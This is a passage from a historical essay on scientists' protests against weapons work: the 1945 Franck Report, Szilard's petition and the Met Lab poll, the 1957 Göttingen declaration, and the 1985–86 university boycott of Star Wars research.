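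Compton then helped to judge the report he had criticised, as a member of the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel with Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, and the physicists Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. On 16 June Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, told Stimson that some of their colleagues wanted a purely technical demonstration and others wanted the military use most likely to bring surrender. The panel sided with the second group, saying it could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". It gave this advice while disclaiming any special competence in the political and military problems that the bomb raised. On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its earlier recommendation to use the bomb as soon as possible.

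The museum says it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report, but he probably learned what was in it. Burr's collection includes a memorandum of 26 June in which George Harrison, Stimson's assistant on atomic matters, summarised the report's basic arguments for him. The next day Ralph Bard, under secretary of the navy and a member of the Interim Committee, wrote a memorandum proposing that the United States give Japan a preliminary warning. His dissent did not change the plan either, although he had rank, access and a vote on the committee.

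### Szilard's petition

Szilard had been trying to reach the president since March. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to see Szilard, but Roosevelt died in April with the letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then met James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who thought an American bomb would make the Soviets easier to manage.

His next attempt was a petition to Truman. The first version, dated 3 July, asked the president to rule out atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. According to the editors' note to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, it drew 59 signatures at the Met Lab, and Szilard rewrote it to win more. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the first bomb test. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing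 them, had refused to surrender. It carried 70 names including Szilard's, only 11 more than the blunter first version. Most signers were not prominent. They included junior chemists, research assistants and a technician, though Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, also signed. Of the seven members of the Franck committee, only Szilard and Nickson signed this version.

Szilard also sent the first version to the project's other sites. At Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, it spread quickly until the military stopped its circulation, arguing that it implied the project had a usable weapon. Edward Teller was supposed to circulate it at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer talked him out of doing so. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Teller recalls the argument that scientists had no business meddling in political pressure.

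Groves insisted that the Chicago petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until August and then sent it to Stimson's office, where an assistant filed it as secret. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before Hiroshima.

### The poll

Compton also had Farrington Daniels poll the Met Lab's staff. Daniels had section chiefs show people five options and collect numbered slips in envelopes. About 150 people voted, roughly two-thirds of the academic staff polled, according to Daniels (1945), *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*.

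| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring a quick surrender at the least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
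| Withhold the bomb from military use but demonstrate it publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Daniels dated the vote to Thursday 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday. Boing Boing's *The Manhattan Project Poll on the Use of Atomic Weapons, July 1945* (2008) places the vote before the 16 July test, which would fit Thursday 12 July.

The result depends on what voters took a "military demonstration in Japan" to mean. If it meant dropping one bomb on a military target, 92 of the 150 accepted an attack on Japan as the first step. If it meant a display intended to spare lives, 127 wanted something milder than immediate full use. Unlike the petition, the poll counted the people who disagreed. Only 19 voters wanted to withhold the bomb from military use altogether, which was close to what the first version of Szilard's petition had asked for.

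### Publication and the campaign for civilian control

The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the bomb's existence, and within weeks the Chicago scientists began speaking publicly. Members of the Franck group helped found what became the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In October 1945 Rabinowitch and the physicist John Simpson published an article in *Life* arguing that scientists had a moral duty to warn the public and policymakers about nuclear weapons.

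The immediate fight was over who would run atomic energy in peacetime. The May–Johnson bill was widely seen as leaving the military in charge, while a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon gave control to civilians. The Atomic Scientists of Chicago campaigned for McMahon's bill. The physicist Edward Condon was scientific adviser to McMahon's Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) when it questioned Groves that November. Truman signed an amended version of McMahon's bill on 1 August 1946.

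The Franck Report came out during this period. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, writes that Rabinowitch asked for its declassification in January 1946 as part of the campaign. The officer who relayed the request noted that most of the contents were already public, and guessed that the scientists wanted to show they had seen the political problems before the bombs fell. The report could prove this because it was dated before Hiroshima.

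The *Bulletin* printed the Franck Report in May 1946, after censors had removed a passage on how the way the bomb was revealed might ruin the chance of international agreement. They also cut a sentence, which Wellerstein recovered from the original, expressing the fear that other nations would see the United States as "a nascent Germany". The report probably did little to pass the Atomic Energy Act, since it appeared only three months before Truman signed. The scientists' lobbying must have done more, and it was easier than in June 1945 because the public now knew what the bomb could do and nobody had to take an insider's word for the danger.

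The *Bulletin* published the poll in February 1948. Szilard's petition stayed secret longer, apparently until about November 1961, the date of the declassification stamp on the archive copy of his covering letter to other sites.

### Why the warning failed in 1945

One explanation is that the warning carried little weight because the scientists risked little by giving it. Szilard (1945) nearly conceded this in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*. He compared his colleagues with Germans who had kept quiet under the Nazis, and noted that Americans could protest without risking life or liberty, though they might annoy the people in charge. He wanted scientists to go on record however small their chance of influencing events.

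Szilard underestimated the personal consequences. On the day he wrote the letter, Groves was asking Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, for details of a 1943 conversation that might have shown that Szilard had given away secrets. (Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been good "to the point of brusqueness".) Two later lists sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", and record when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. The museum writes that few signers went on working in the weapons industry, some because they could not get security clearance and others because they still objected to the work. None of this was visible in July 1945, so it did not make the petition more convincing.

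A visible sacrifice would not have helped much, because sincerity was hardly the issue. The Scientific Panel accepted that its colleagues meant what they said but disagreed with them about what would save lives. Groves did question their motives. In 1963 he described the Chicago objectors as bitterly anti-German people who did not seem to feel the same way about Japan, and who cared less than he did about American soldiers. But people with those motives might have resigned just as readily. Stimson also already knew about the danger of an arms race. In a September 1944 memorandum in Burr's collection, his advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned him about it and about the limits of secrecy. Congress and the public would have learned the most from the Chicago scientists, who could not legally tell them.

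The other explanation is that the government had already decided. The Interim Committee recommended using the bomb on 1 June, ten days before Franck's committee finished. Byers cites historians who believe that Truman made the decision with Byrnes that day, and a 6 June diary entry in which Stimson treats it as made. Planners had discussed a Japanese target as early as May 1943. The minutes of the Combined Policy Committee (1945) record Britain's formal consent on 4 July 1945, before Szilard finished the final version of his petition. Historians disagree about how much Truman decided. Barton Bernstein argues that he never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb, while Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think he made a real choice.

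Parts of the plan could still change in the summer of 1945. Groves wanted Kyoto as the first target, but Stimson refused because of the city's place in Japanese history. Groves says he asked again at least half a dozen times, and Truman backed Stimson. An official with authority could spare a city, but nobody with that kind of authority was pressing the far bigger question of whether to use the bomb at all. The timing therefore explains more of the failure than how little the protesters sacrificed, and secrecy explains why nobody outside the government could reopen the question.

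In the reply to Groves published in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, Cherwell recalled that before the war Szilard had advocated an agreement among scientists not to help with lethal uses of the chain reaction, which would have been a stronger measure than a petition. By July 1945, a joint resignation at the Met Lab would have come too late to slow the work, because the laboratory had finished its main job and Los Alamos was already testing the bomb. If the 19 voters who opposed any military use are a guide, it would also have been small. And Groves could have silenced those who resigned, as his security chief had silenced Rotblat.

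A resignation before Hiroshima might have had more influence after August, when the scientists could talk about it. If twenty physicists had resigned, Congress would have found it harder to dismiss their objections as hindsight. But they would also have had to justify resigning to a country that widely credited the bomb with ending the war, and the campaign for McMahon's bill drew much of its credibility from people who had helped build the bomb.

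## Eighteen German physicists refuse nuclear weapons work, 1957

On 12 April 1957, eighteen West German scientists announced that they would take no part in making, testing or using nuclear weapons. Szilard had advocated this kind of promise before the war. West Germany had no bomb project for their refusal to slow down, so any effect it had at the time must have come from how politicians, newspapers and voters responded.

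The signers included Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, who had discovered nuclear fission, and Max Born and Werner Heisenberg, two founders of quantum mechanics. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist and Heisenberg's closest adviser, organised the declaration. Lorenz (2011) points out in *Protest der Physiker* that all but two of the eighteen had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project, the programme that Rotblat had gone to Los Alamos to counter. The text became known as the Göttingen declaration because Hahn's office in Göttingen sent it to the press.

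### From a private letter to a public refusal

The dispute began in private. Franz Josef Strauss, the minister for atomic affairs, had impressed his scientific advisers by learning the subject quickly. But over wine in the evenings he told them he would like nuclear weapons for the Bundeswehr, West Germany's new armed forces. He became defence minister in October 1956, and the next month thirteen physicists sent him a letter they had drafted at Heisenberg's house.

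Kollert (2000) reprints the main passages of the physicists' letter to Strauss. They told him that none of them would be prepared to work on German nuclear weapons. Since they had no work to withhold, they threatened him with publicity, saying they would not be able to keep quiet in public if this government or a later one meant to buy or make such weapons. They would treat the letter as confidential if he gave them a binding assurance that their fears were groundless.

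Strauss received a delegation in late January 1957, shouted at them and threatened them with the law on treason. He said he wanted European weapons within NATO, not a national German arsenal. Weizsäcker later wrote that the delegation left silenced but not convinced. Several of the physicists felt the letter had been enough and did not want to go further.

Chancellor Konrad Adenauer changed their minds at a press conference on 5 April, when he said that tactical nuclear weapons were "nothing more than a further development of artillery" and that German troops would naturally need the latest types. Lorenz notes that this was ordinary military language at the time, and that President Eisenhower talked about nuclear weapons in much the same way. Heisenberg and Weizsäcker had wanted a public declaration since the summer of 1956, and Weizsäcker recalled smiling to himself when he read the remark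 because he would now get one. He and Walther Gerlach gathered the signatures within a week, and ten of the thirteen who had written to Strauss signed again.

The *Göttingen Declaration* began by explaining that tactical nuclear weapons have "the same destructive effects as normal atomic bombs", and that each could do roughly what the first bomb had done to Hiroshima. The signers knew of no way to protect large populations from hydrogen bombs. They said they were not competent to advise the great powers, but thought that a small country like West Germany would protect itself best by voluntarily giving up nuclear weapons of every kind. Each signer refused to help in any way with "the production, the tests, or the application of atomic weapons" (Bopp, Born and colleagues, 1957, English translation). The German sentence begins with a word that means "in any case", so the refusal held whether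 or not the government accepted their advice. They ended by offering to keep working on peaceful nuclear energy.

### What the refusal told outsiders

In 1954 Adenauer had promised West Germany's allies that it would not make nuclear weapons on its soil. After the declaration, some signers confirmed that nobody had asked them to build a bomb and said they had been thinking of the future. None of them gave up a job or a salary. Their refusal therefore resembles a graduate student's pledge never to take SDI money the student had no plans to seek.

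They also had reasons to sign that had little to do with how dangerous the weapons were. Lorenz argues that the physicists wanted the public to see civilian nuclear power, on which their research depended, as separate from the bomb. Heisenberg was annoyed with Adenauer over research policy. He could also play down risks when it suited him, and once described the nuclear industry as simply a further development of the chemical industry. Another historian, Alexandra Rese, adds that the signers did not want people to suspect them a second time of collaborating on a German bomb. These mixed motives make the signatures weaker evidence that the physicists were alarmed.

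The declaration revealed more about the government than about the science, which physicists in other countries could check, as Rotblat did when he analyzed the Bikini fallout. Many of the signers advised the government on nuclear matters, and they disclosed that some of them had taken their worries to the responsible ministers months earlier. Newspaper readers could infer that the government's own experts had asked for reassurance in private and had not been satisfied.

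Readers who became more suspicious of the government were right to. In the autumn of 1956 Adenauer had opened secret talks with France and Italy about cooperating on nuclear arms, and in December he told his cabinet that West Germany urgently needed tactical nuclear weapons. He still assured the public that the government had no plans to acquire any, which Lorenz calls a lie. It is unclear whether Heisenberg knew of the talks. The signers may have understood the government's intentions mainly from what Strauss had told them.

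### The government's answer

Strauss called the declaration a reckless experiment and accused the professors of helping communism. Adenauer said the question was political and outside their competence. But even conservative newspapers that usually supported the government praised the eighteen for their courage. With an election due in September, Adenauer invited the physicists to talk.

Five of the physicists went to the chancellery on 17 April: Hahn, Gerlach, Weizsäcker, Max von Laue and Wolfgang Riezler. Heisenberg refused to go. Adenauer spoke for 45 minutes, and two generals used a world map to explain the military problems that giving up nuclear weapons would cause. After lunch, Adenauer proposed a joint statement, as if the idea had just occurred to him, and his press chief, Felix von Eckardt, produced a draft. Strauss turned pale and trembled when the scientists won some changes, but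 the final statement still suited Adenauer.

According to the statement, both sides wanted general disarmament, and the scientists had criticised West Germany only because they had to begin with their own country. The statement left out the scientists' view that West Germany would be safest without nuclear weapons. The government repeated Adenauer's 1954 promise not to produce them, and said it therefore had no reason to ask the scientists for help. As for weapons made by other countries, Eckardt said only that the Bundeswehr would not receive any for the next 18 to 24 months. Lorenz thinks Adenauer conceded almost nothing by this, since no decision was due in that time.

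Adenauer's party also had the support of a physicist, Pascual Jordan, who had worked out part of quantum mechanics with Born and Heisenberg in the 1920s. In a pamphlet with a print run of 100,000, he argued that physicists were on average less qualified to judge security policy than a citizen who read the newspaper every day. The party gave him a safe place on its list of candidates, and he sat in parliament for four years without making a speech. He was no less partisan than the people he criticised, but he had identified a weakness in their declaration. It combined the eighteen's expert knowledge of what a tactical bomb would do to a town with a claim outside their expertise, that a West Germany without nuclear weapons would be safer from the Soviet Union.

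### How much the refusal itself mattered

An earlier appeal by some of the same people offers a rough comparison. In July 1955 eighteen Nobel laureates, meeting on the island of Mainau in Lake Constance, warned that nations must renounce force or cease to exist. Born, Hahn and Heisenberg led the effort, Weizsäcker probably wrote the final text, and more than fifty laureates eventually signed. The appeal had no political consequences, and Hahn and Weizsäcker were disappointed.

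The Mainau signers were more eminent than the Göttingen eighteen and gave much the same warning, but they addressed every government and did not pledge to refuse any work. The Göttingen declaration named one government and contradicted a remark its leader, Adenauer, had made a week earlier, in an election year. Because these things differed as well as the refusal, the comparison cannot show how much the refusal added. Lorenz attributes much of the declaration's effect to the opening Adenauer's remark gave the physicists and to the newspapers. He thinks Adenauer would soon have ignored the professors without their coverage.

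### Opinion moved, but the vote did not

West German opinion on nuclear weapons shifted at about the same time. A year before the declaration, 49% of respondents in an Allensbach institute poll opposed nuclear arms for the Bundeswehr. In April 1957, 64% did. The share who believed in effective protection against nuclear weapons fell from 20% in 1955 to 5% in April 1957. Adenauer's approval ratings dropped for several weeks.

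Lorenz thinks the declaration probably contributed but says nobody can now establish a direct link. The earlier polls were at least a year old, so some of the change may have come before April. Adenauer's remark would have alarmed some people by itself. On 23 April the missionary doctor Albert Schweitzer, whom many of Adenauer's voters revered, broadcast his own warning about radioactivity, and Adenauer complained that people were treating it as gospel.

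The opposition Social Democrats (SPD) put the scientists' main demands into a parliamentary motion, and the liberal Free Democrats, also in opposition, came out against nuclear arms for the Bundeswehr. Adenauer was worried enough to suggest that his cabinet temporarily accept the opposition's rejection of nuclear launchers. Yet in the September election his Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies won 50.2% of the vote, against 31.8% for the SPD. Most voters feared the Soviet Union more than nuclear weapons, and Adenauer moved the campaign on to other subjects.

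On 25 March 1958 the new majority in the Bundestag, the West German parliament, resolved to equip the armed forces with "the most modern weapons" so they could meet their NATO obligations, which in practice opened the way to nuclear-capable arms. Two days earlier the SPD and the trade unions had launched the campaign *Kampf dem Atomtod* ("Fight Atomic Death") at a rally in Frankfurt. Between April and June about 325,000 people joined its demonstrations, and some carried placards asking whether one chancellor could be cleverer than eighteen atomic scientists. At least 120,000 people demonstrated in Hamburg on a single day.

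The eighteen gave the campaign an argument and some prestige, but the crowds came a year after their declaration, when parliament was deciding the matter. Lorenz concludes that the declaration by itself brought hardly anyone onto the streets. The campaign also led to refusals that could have delayed actual work. The unions promised to support members who refused on grounds of conscience to help build nuclear launch sites, and 10,000 workers in Braunschweig and Wolfsburg briefly went on strike.

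The campaign did not last long. The Constitutional Court stopped plans for referendums in Hamburg and Bremen, and in July 1958 the Christian Democrats won an absolute majority in the North Rhine-Westphalia state election. The SPD then dropped the issue. Weizsäcker studied American strategy on a visit to the United States and concluded in 1958 that mutual nuclear deterrence was the only workable arrangement for the time being, a view close to Adenauer's. Protesters continued without the SPD in the yearly Easter marches, which grew to about 100,000 people by 1964.

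### Did the protest kill a bomb programme?

The declaration later gained a reputation for success. In 1988 Steve Nadis, reporting on the Star Wars boycott in Science for the People's *Science and the Military*, cited the German protest as a precedent and wrote that it had "completely killed the program". The German magazine Ossietzky made a milder claim for the sixtieth anniversary in 2017, reporting that the government's plan had failed and that Germany still had no nuclear weapons of its own, though it had a share in NATO's.

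The record does not support Nadis. There was no German bomb programme to stop, since Adenauer had renounced production three years earlier. In 1957 he and Strauss wanted German troops to be able to fire nuclear weapons, and they largely succeeded. In early May, less than a month after the declaration, the government secretly accepted an American proposal to give NATO members nuclear launchers while the United States kept control of the warheads. By 1963 the Bundeswehr had several kinds of launcher, including the short-range weapons that Adenauer had compared to artillery. Neither Germany nor the United States could fire the warheads without the other's agreement. In 1966 the SPD entered government and accepted the arrangement.

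West Germany came closest to a bomb programme through its secret cooperation with France and Italy, which continued for more than a year after the protest. The three governments formalised the cooperation at the end of 1957. Charles de Gaulle ended it for France's own reasons after he returned to power in the summer of 1958. West Germany's allies, above all the United States, did not want it to have nuclear weapons of its own, and it could not get them against their wishes. Lorenz therefore calls it a clear exaggeration to say that the eighteen played a substantial part in keeping Germany non-nuclear. He doubts that they influenced government policy for more than a few months.

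It is easier to defend the smaller claim that, after April 1957, any chancellor who proposed a national bomb would have had to explain why the country's best-known physicists refused to work on it. Weizsäcker later said that the aim had been to create a climate in which nobody could seriously consider such a bomb. If de Gaulle had not ended the joint project, Bonn would have needed nuclear physicists, and the refusal might also have made them harder to recruit. Bonn could probably have found others, since the eighteen professors could not bind their students.

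The signers benefited from the declaration. Their biographies routinely mention it, and it made Weizsäcker a sought-after authority on war and peace. The main drawback for them was quarrels with ministers and with Jordan, whom Gerlach faced in court in a defamation case.

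## The university boycott of Star Wars research, 1985–86

Unlike the German physicists of 1957, who refused work that nobody had offered them, American academics in 1985 refused money that a government office was actively trying to distribute.

President Reagan had called on scientists in March 1983 to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". SDI, the research programme that followed, had a planned budget of $26 billion over five years. In the autumn of 1984 its managers opened an Innovative Science and Technology office, under James Ionson, to draw in universities and small businesses. "People go where the bucks are," Ionson said, according to Science for the People. In a 1985 briefing document for possible grant-holders, his office described the response from academic, business and government laboratories as "immediate and overwhelming". It had received about 3,000 enquiries, though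 these may have shown interest in the funding rather than support for the programme.

According to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*, Ionson told university researchers in March 1985 that academic participation would add prestige and "influence the Congress to be more generous in funding the program". In early June, Paul Gray, the president of MIT, objected to this "manipulative effort to garner implicit institutional endorsement". He accused the SDI office of using universities as political instruments to cut short a public debate. MIT's professors could still take the money, but Gray insisted that their participation did not imply MIT's approval. Ionson later dismissed as "absolute garbage" the idea that his programme was partly a way to win support on campuses, according to Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*.

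David Mermin, a physicist at Cornell, thought disclaimers like Gray's were useless. He told Physics Today that every application for SDI money would convey a scientific endorsement to Congress, whatever the applicant said about it. If he was right, researchers who applied signaled support whether they meant to or not, and those who wanted to signal opposition had to refuse in public.

### The pledge and its signers

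Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student at Cornell, and David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher there, started a campaign against SDI grants in May 1985. John Kogut and Michael Weissman, physicists at the University of Illinois, wrote a separate petition, and the organisers later merged the two efforts.

In the Cornell wording of mid-June, the signers argued that SDI and its political acceptance both depended on individual scientists taking part, and they offered their refusal as a step towards halting the programme. In the merged text, which APS reproduces, they called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous". They warned that participants would lend their institution's name to the programme just when its backers wanted prestigious institutions to impress Congress. They promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and hoped "to persuade the public and Congress" to stop supporting it. Eight computer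 scientists at Berkeley, among them Richard Karp and Manuel Blum, closed their own statement of refusal in almost the same words (Thompson, Lawler and colleagues (1985), *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*).

Most signers had never worked on SDI, and their reasons were already in the newspapers: a leakproof shield was not feasible, and trying to build one would speed up the arms race and endanger treaties. It was harder for outsiders to tell how many scientists agreed. Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who ran SDI, claimed in the autumn of 1985 that only "a few diehards" still opposed it, and a list of names was a good way to answer him. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a campaign group, already had about 1,000 scientists on record against SDI, including 54 Nobel laureates. But a list of famous people is weak evidence of what ordinary faculty thought. The pledge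 organisers went through physics departments one at a time, so they could report what share of each had signed.

Physics Today published early figures for Illinois, and The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) reported on the boycott's spread that autumn. The count for May 1986 comes from Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*.

| Date | Signers | Share of departments |
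|---|---|---|
| End of September 1985 | About 200 at the University of Illinois | 53 of 73 physics faculty at Illinois |
| October 1985 | Pledge at more than 40 campuses | Majority of physics faculty at 12; a third of Harvard's physicists |
| 13 May 1986 | 3,700 faculty and 2,800 graduate students | Majorities in 59 physics research departments |
| Late 1987 | Over 7,000 in the US and over 12,000 worldwide | 57% of faculty at the 20 top-rated physics departments |

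Nearly all the American signers joined in the first year. Vera Kistiakowsky, who had circulated the pledge at MIT, saw little point in pushing it further because she did not want to harass people who had already declined.

The pledge had less support among engineers, whose work was closer to what SDI needed. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts, mostly specialists in microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams. Simon Worden, an assistant to Abrahamson, argued in 1986 that only a small percentage of the technical and engineering community had signed, and that very little SDI research was basic research anyway.

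### What a signature cost

Roger Newton, a physicist at Indiana University, agreed that SDI was ill conceived and a waste of money, but he disliked the pledge. He pointed out in a letter to Physics Today that many signers worked in fields where they were very unlikely to do SDI research. He thought it hypocritical to use a "pretense of self-restraint" to tell others what not to do.

Weissman and Kogut replied that they could both have applied for SDI money. Kogut wanted to build a compact supercomputer, and Weissman had consulted on infrared detectors for Rockwell, a defence contractor. They wrote that nearly all the senior signers had risked irritating the agencies that funded them, and nearly all the junior ones had "drastically limited their options in the job market", though they did not claim that most signers would have received SDI money soon. Elliott Lieb, a physicist and mathematician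 at Princeton, says in *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* that refusing the money "probably will hurt" individual researchers.

The risk to other grants is the better answer to Newton, because the Pentagon paid for a great deal of university research besides SDI. In July 1985 Donald Hicks, the incoming under secretary of defense for research, told senators that he did not want department money going to people who were outspoken in rejecting its aims, "even for basic research". The following spring he told an interviewer that professors could make statements, but that they were also "free to keep their mouths shut" and he was free not to fund them. The department said Hicks had been speaking hypothetically. Colonel Paul Theuer, who directed an Army engineering laboratory at the University of Illinois, went further in 1985 and ordered his staff to stop working with anyone who had dissociated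 themselves from SDI. He withdrew the order after heavy criticism.

Signing was risky for some physicists because even those who would never have asked for SDI money could have a Navy grant to lose. It is hard to know how often people lost funding for signing. Officials retreated when their threats became public, and a grant officer who quietly turned down a signer would have had no reason to explain why. Charles Schwartz, a Berkeley physicist who had stopped teaching physics majors so as not to train weapons makers, thought signing a petition "relatively easy" by comparison. The threats also make it harder to tell why some researchers didn't sign, since those who depended on Pentagon money had a reason not to, whatever they thought of SDI.

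### The letter from the laboratories

Scientists at government and industrial laboratories ran their own campaign in 1986. Anderson, Backus and colleagues (1986) wrote an open letter to Congress and collected about 2,100 signatures from people at more than 130 laboratories. The fourteen sponsors included five Nobel laureates, a former director of Argonne National Laboratory and a former head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos. The signers complained that the administration had given the "erroneous impression" of "virtually unanimous support" among scientists, and they asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research.

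They did not pledge to refuse anything. Pierre Hohenberg of Bell Laboratories, one of the sponsors, explained that most laboratory staff never had to solicit funds, so a promise not to do so would be meaningless. A promise not to work on SDI, he said, would be "the same as saying you want to quit your job".

The professors could refuse with little risk because few of them depended on SDI, while many laboratory scientists could have refused only by resigning. The professors promised more than the laboratory scientists did, but the laboratory list included people who had run weapons research and knew it far better. The laboratory scientists also took some risk, since they were openly criticising a programme that some of their employers worked on.

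### David Parnas resigns

One expert, David Parnas, did resign, and he attracted wide press coverage in the summer of 1985. Parnas was a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in British Columbia and an American citizen with secret clearances. He had worked with the US Navy since the early 1970s and had led a project to rewrite the navigation and weapons software of a fighter jet. In May 1985 the SDI office asked him to join a panel, at $1,000 a day, on the computing needed to manage a battle against incoming missiles. He attended its first meeting, spent two weeks writing papers on the problems, and resigned on 28 June.

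Parnas sent eight short essays with his resignation and then published them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). The paper begins with why software is less reliable than bridges or radios. Continuous mathematics describes most traditional engineering products, so a small change in the load produces a small change in behaviour, and an engineer who keeps every part within its normal range can predict how the product will behave. A program has an enormous number of separate states, and one wrong step can produce a completely different result. Computer chips also have many states, but they repeat a few small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively. Programs lack this repetition, so programmers find and correct errors mainly by running the software and watching it fail.

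Parnas argued that SDI ruled out each part of that process:

- Programmers would have to write the software without knowing how enemy warheads and decoys would behave, and the enemy could change them on the day.
- Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before a nuclear attack.
- The battle might last half an hour, which would leave no time to find an error and fix it.
- The computers would have to meet strict deadlines while the enemy was destroying an unpredictable part of the network.

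He then considered the proposed remedies. Mathematicians could prove some programs correct, but the ones he had seen proved were under 500 lines long, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification of what the SDI software had to do. Artificial intelligence, meaning rules copied from human experts, would be even less predictable, and for some of the tasks no human experts existed. Better programming methods reduced errors but did not remove them. He wrote that he could not build the system even with unlimited resources, and did not expect twenty more years of research to change that. Even if a team thought it had succeeded, he argued, nobody could ever be confident the software would work, because it could not be tested realistically.

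The replies mostly addressed Parnas's argument and hardly touched on his motives. Mohr (1985), in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, quotes Commander James Offutt, the SDI official Parnas had written to. Offutt thought it "probably true" that current programming techniques would be unreliable, but said the panel's job was to find new ones and that computer simulation could provide realistic tests. Charles Seitz, a computer scientist who stayed on the panel, told the Los Angeles Times (*Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*) that he was not convinced either way.

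In December Parnas debated his critics before a Senate subcommittee. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) reports that Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories argued that the software did not have to be perfect, since the American telephone network as a whole was more reliable than any of its parts. Parnas replied that the telephone network had been through years of heavy use and had no enemy trying to make it fail. His reply answers the analogy but leaves open how much protection an imperfect defence might give.

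Parnas sacrificed little by resigning. He gave up the daily fee but stayed on as a Navy consultant, and in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987) he recalls that he expected to lose all his military contracts at once and was surprised when he did not. He was persuasive for other reasons. He had spent more than a decade helping to build weapons and had no general objection to them, so it was hard to mistake him for a habitual protester. Other computer scientists could also check his published arguments without trusting him, because he did not rely on anything confidential he had learned on the panel. He could have written the eight essays without joining it, but they probably would not have put him in the national newspapers if he had not resigned.

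Roy Woodruff, who managed X-ray laser research at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, had more inside knowledge and probably suffered more for his protest. In October 1985 he resigned as an associate director. He said that Edward Teller and his colleague Lowell Wood had given Reagan and the Joint Chiefs of Staff over-optimistic and technically incorrect accounts of the laser, and that by staying in the post he lent them his credibility. According to Woodruff, the laboratory then demoted him to an entry-level analyst's job. He still supported the research and remained at Livermore. Because the weapon was secret, the public could not check his claims as it could check Parnas's about software.

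### What random sampling found

A petition records only the people who agree with it, so UCS hired the polling firm Peter D. Hart Research Associates to find out what other physicists thought. The firm telephoned 549 physicists picked at random from the 1985 membership directory of the American Physical Society.

| Question | Against SDI | For SDI |
|---|---|---|
| Is SDI a step in the wrong or the right direction? | 54% | 29% |
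| Deploy SDI systems? | 62% | 23% |
| Test SDI systems? | 49% | 43% |
| Do basic laboratory research on SDI? | 21% | 77% |

The signers represented their profession fairly on the main question. Two-thirds of the physicists in the poll thought it improbable that SDI could protect the whole population, and 83% expected the Soviet Union to find countermeasures. They were not simply hostile to Reagan, since 47% approved of his general performance. But 77% supported basic research, a finding UCS published even though it opposed SDI, and the pledge covered all SDI money, including money for that research. A member of Congress could correctly have read the list of signers as a vote against the shield, but not as a vote against the research.

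A survey by William Shurcliff, a retired Harvard physicist, produced a far more lopsided result in the spring of 1986. He wrote to all 1,505 members of the National Academy of Sciences living in the United States and received 530 replies, with 461 against SDI and 20 in favour. His letter began by saying that SDI was "doomed to failure", and he intended to use the answers to persuade Congress to cut it, so opponents had more reason to reply than supporters did. The survey shows only that at least 31% of the members he wrote to opposed SDI.

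Lists also understated support for SDI. A new pro-SDI committee, with Frederick Seitz as acting chairman and the physicist John Wheeler among its members, had only about 90 names, half of them physicists. Its spokesman told a Senate subcommittee that thousands of scientists and engineers agreed. He was very likely right, since 29% of the American Physical Society would have been thousands of people. Comparing 6,500 pledges with 90 names would suggest that SDI had almost no scientific supporters, but physicists opposed it by only about two to one.

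Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate at Bell Laboratories, had refused to sign the UCS statement against SDI because he thought scientists should wait for the data before choosing sides. The Hart poll partly supports his colleagues, since it found that opposition was strongest among the physicists who said they knew most about SDI. However, the poll relied on the physicists' own judgment of how much they knew.

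### The argument over academic freedom

Jack Ruina, an MIT professor, had deep concerns about SDI's goals but objected to the boycott in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* (1987). Academics depend on one another's judgement because colleagues review their work. Ruina thought this was healthy when they judged the quality of the work, but harmful when they also judged which causes were just and pressed one another, even informally, to turn down research for political reasons.

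In *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, Philip Siekevitz replied that pressure came from the funding side too. He pointed out that the administration and Congress had made a political decision to fund SDI, so scientists had no obligation to take the money. He agreed that organised resistance could damage the academic enterprise, but thought an uncontrolled nuclear arms race would be far worse.

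Both were describing real pressure. Hicks and Theuer had threatened people's funding, which a disapproving colleague could not do, but a graduate student might have found it hard to refuse a pledge that most of the department's professors had signed. The organisers did stop short of compulsion. Some opponents of SDI at Cornell first wanted to ban the research from campus but dropped the idea, according to the university's vice-president for research, because it would have set a dangerous precedent. At Tufts University a large majority of the faculty voted in October 1985 that SDI research should not take place on campus, but the administration declined to enforce the vote.

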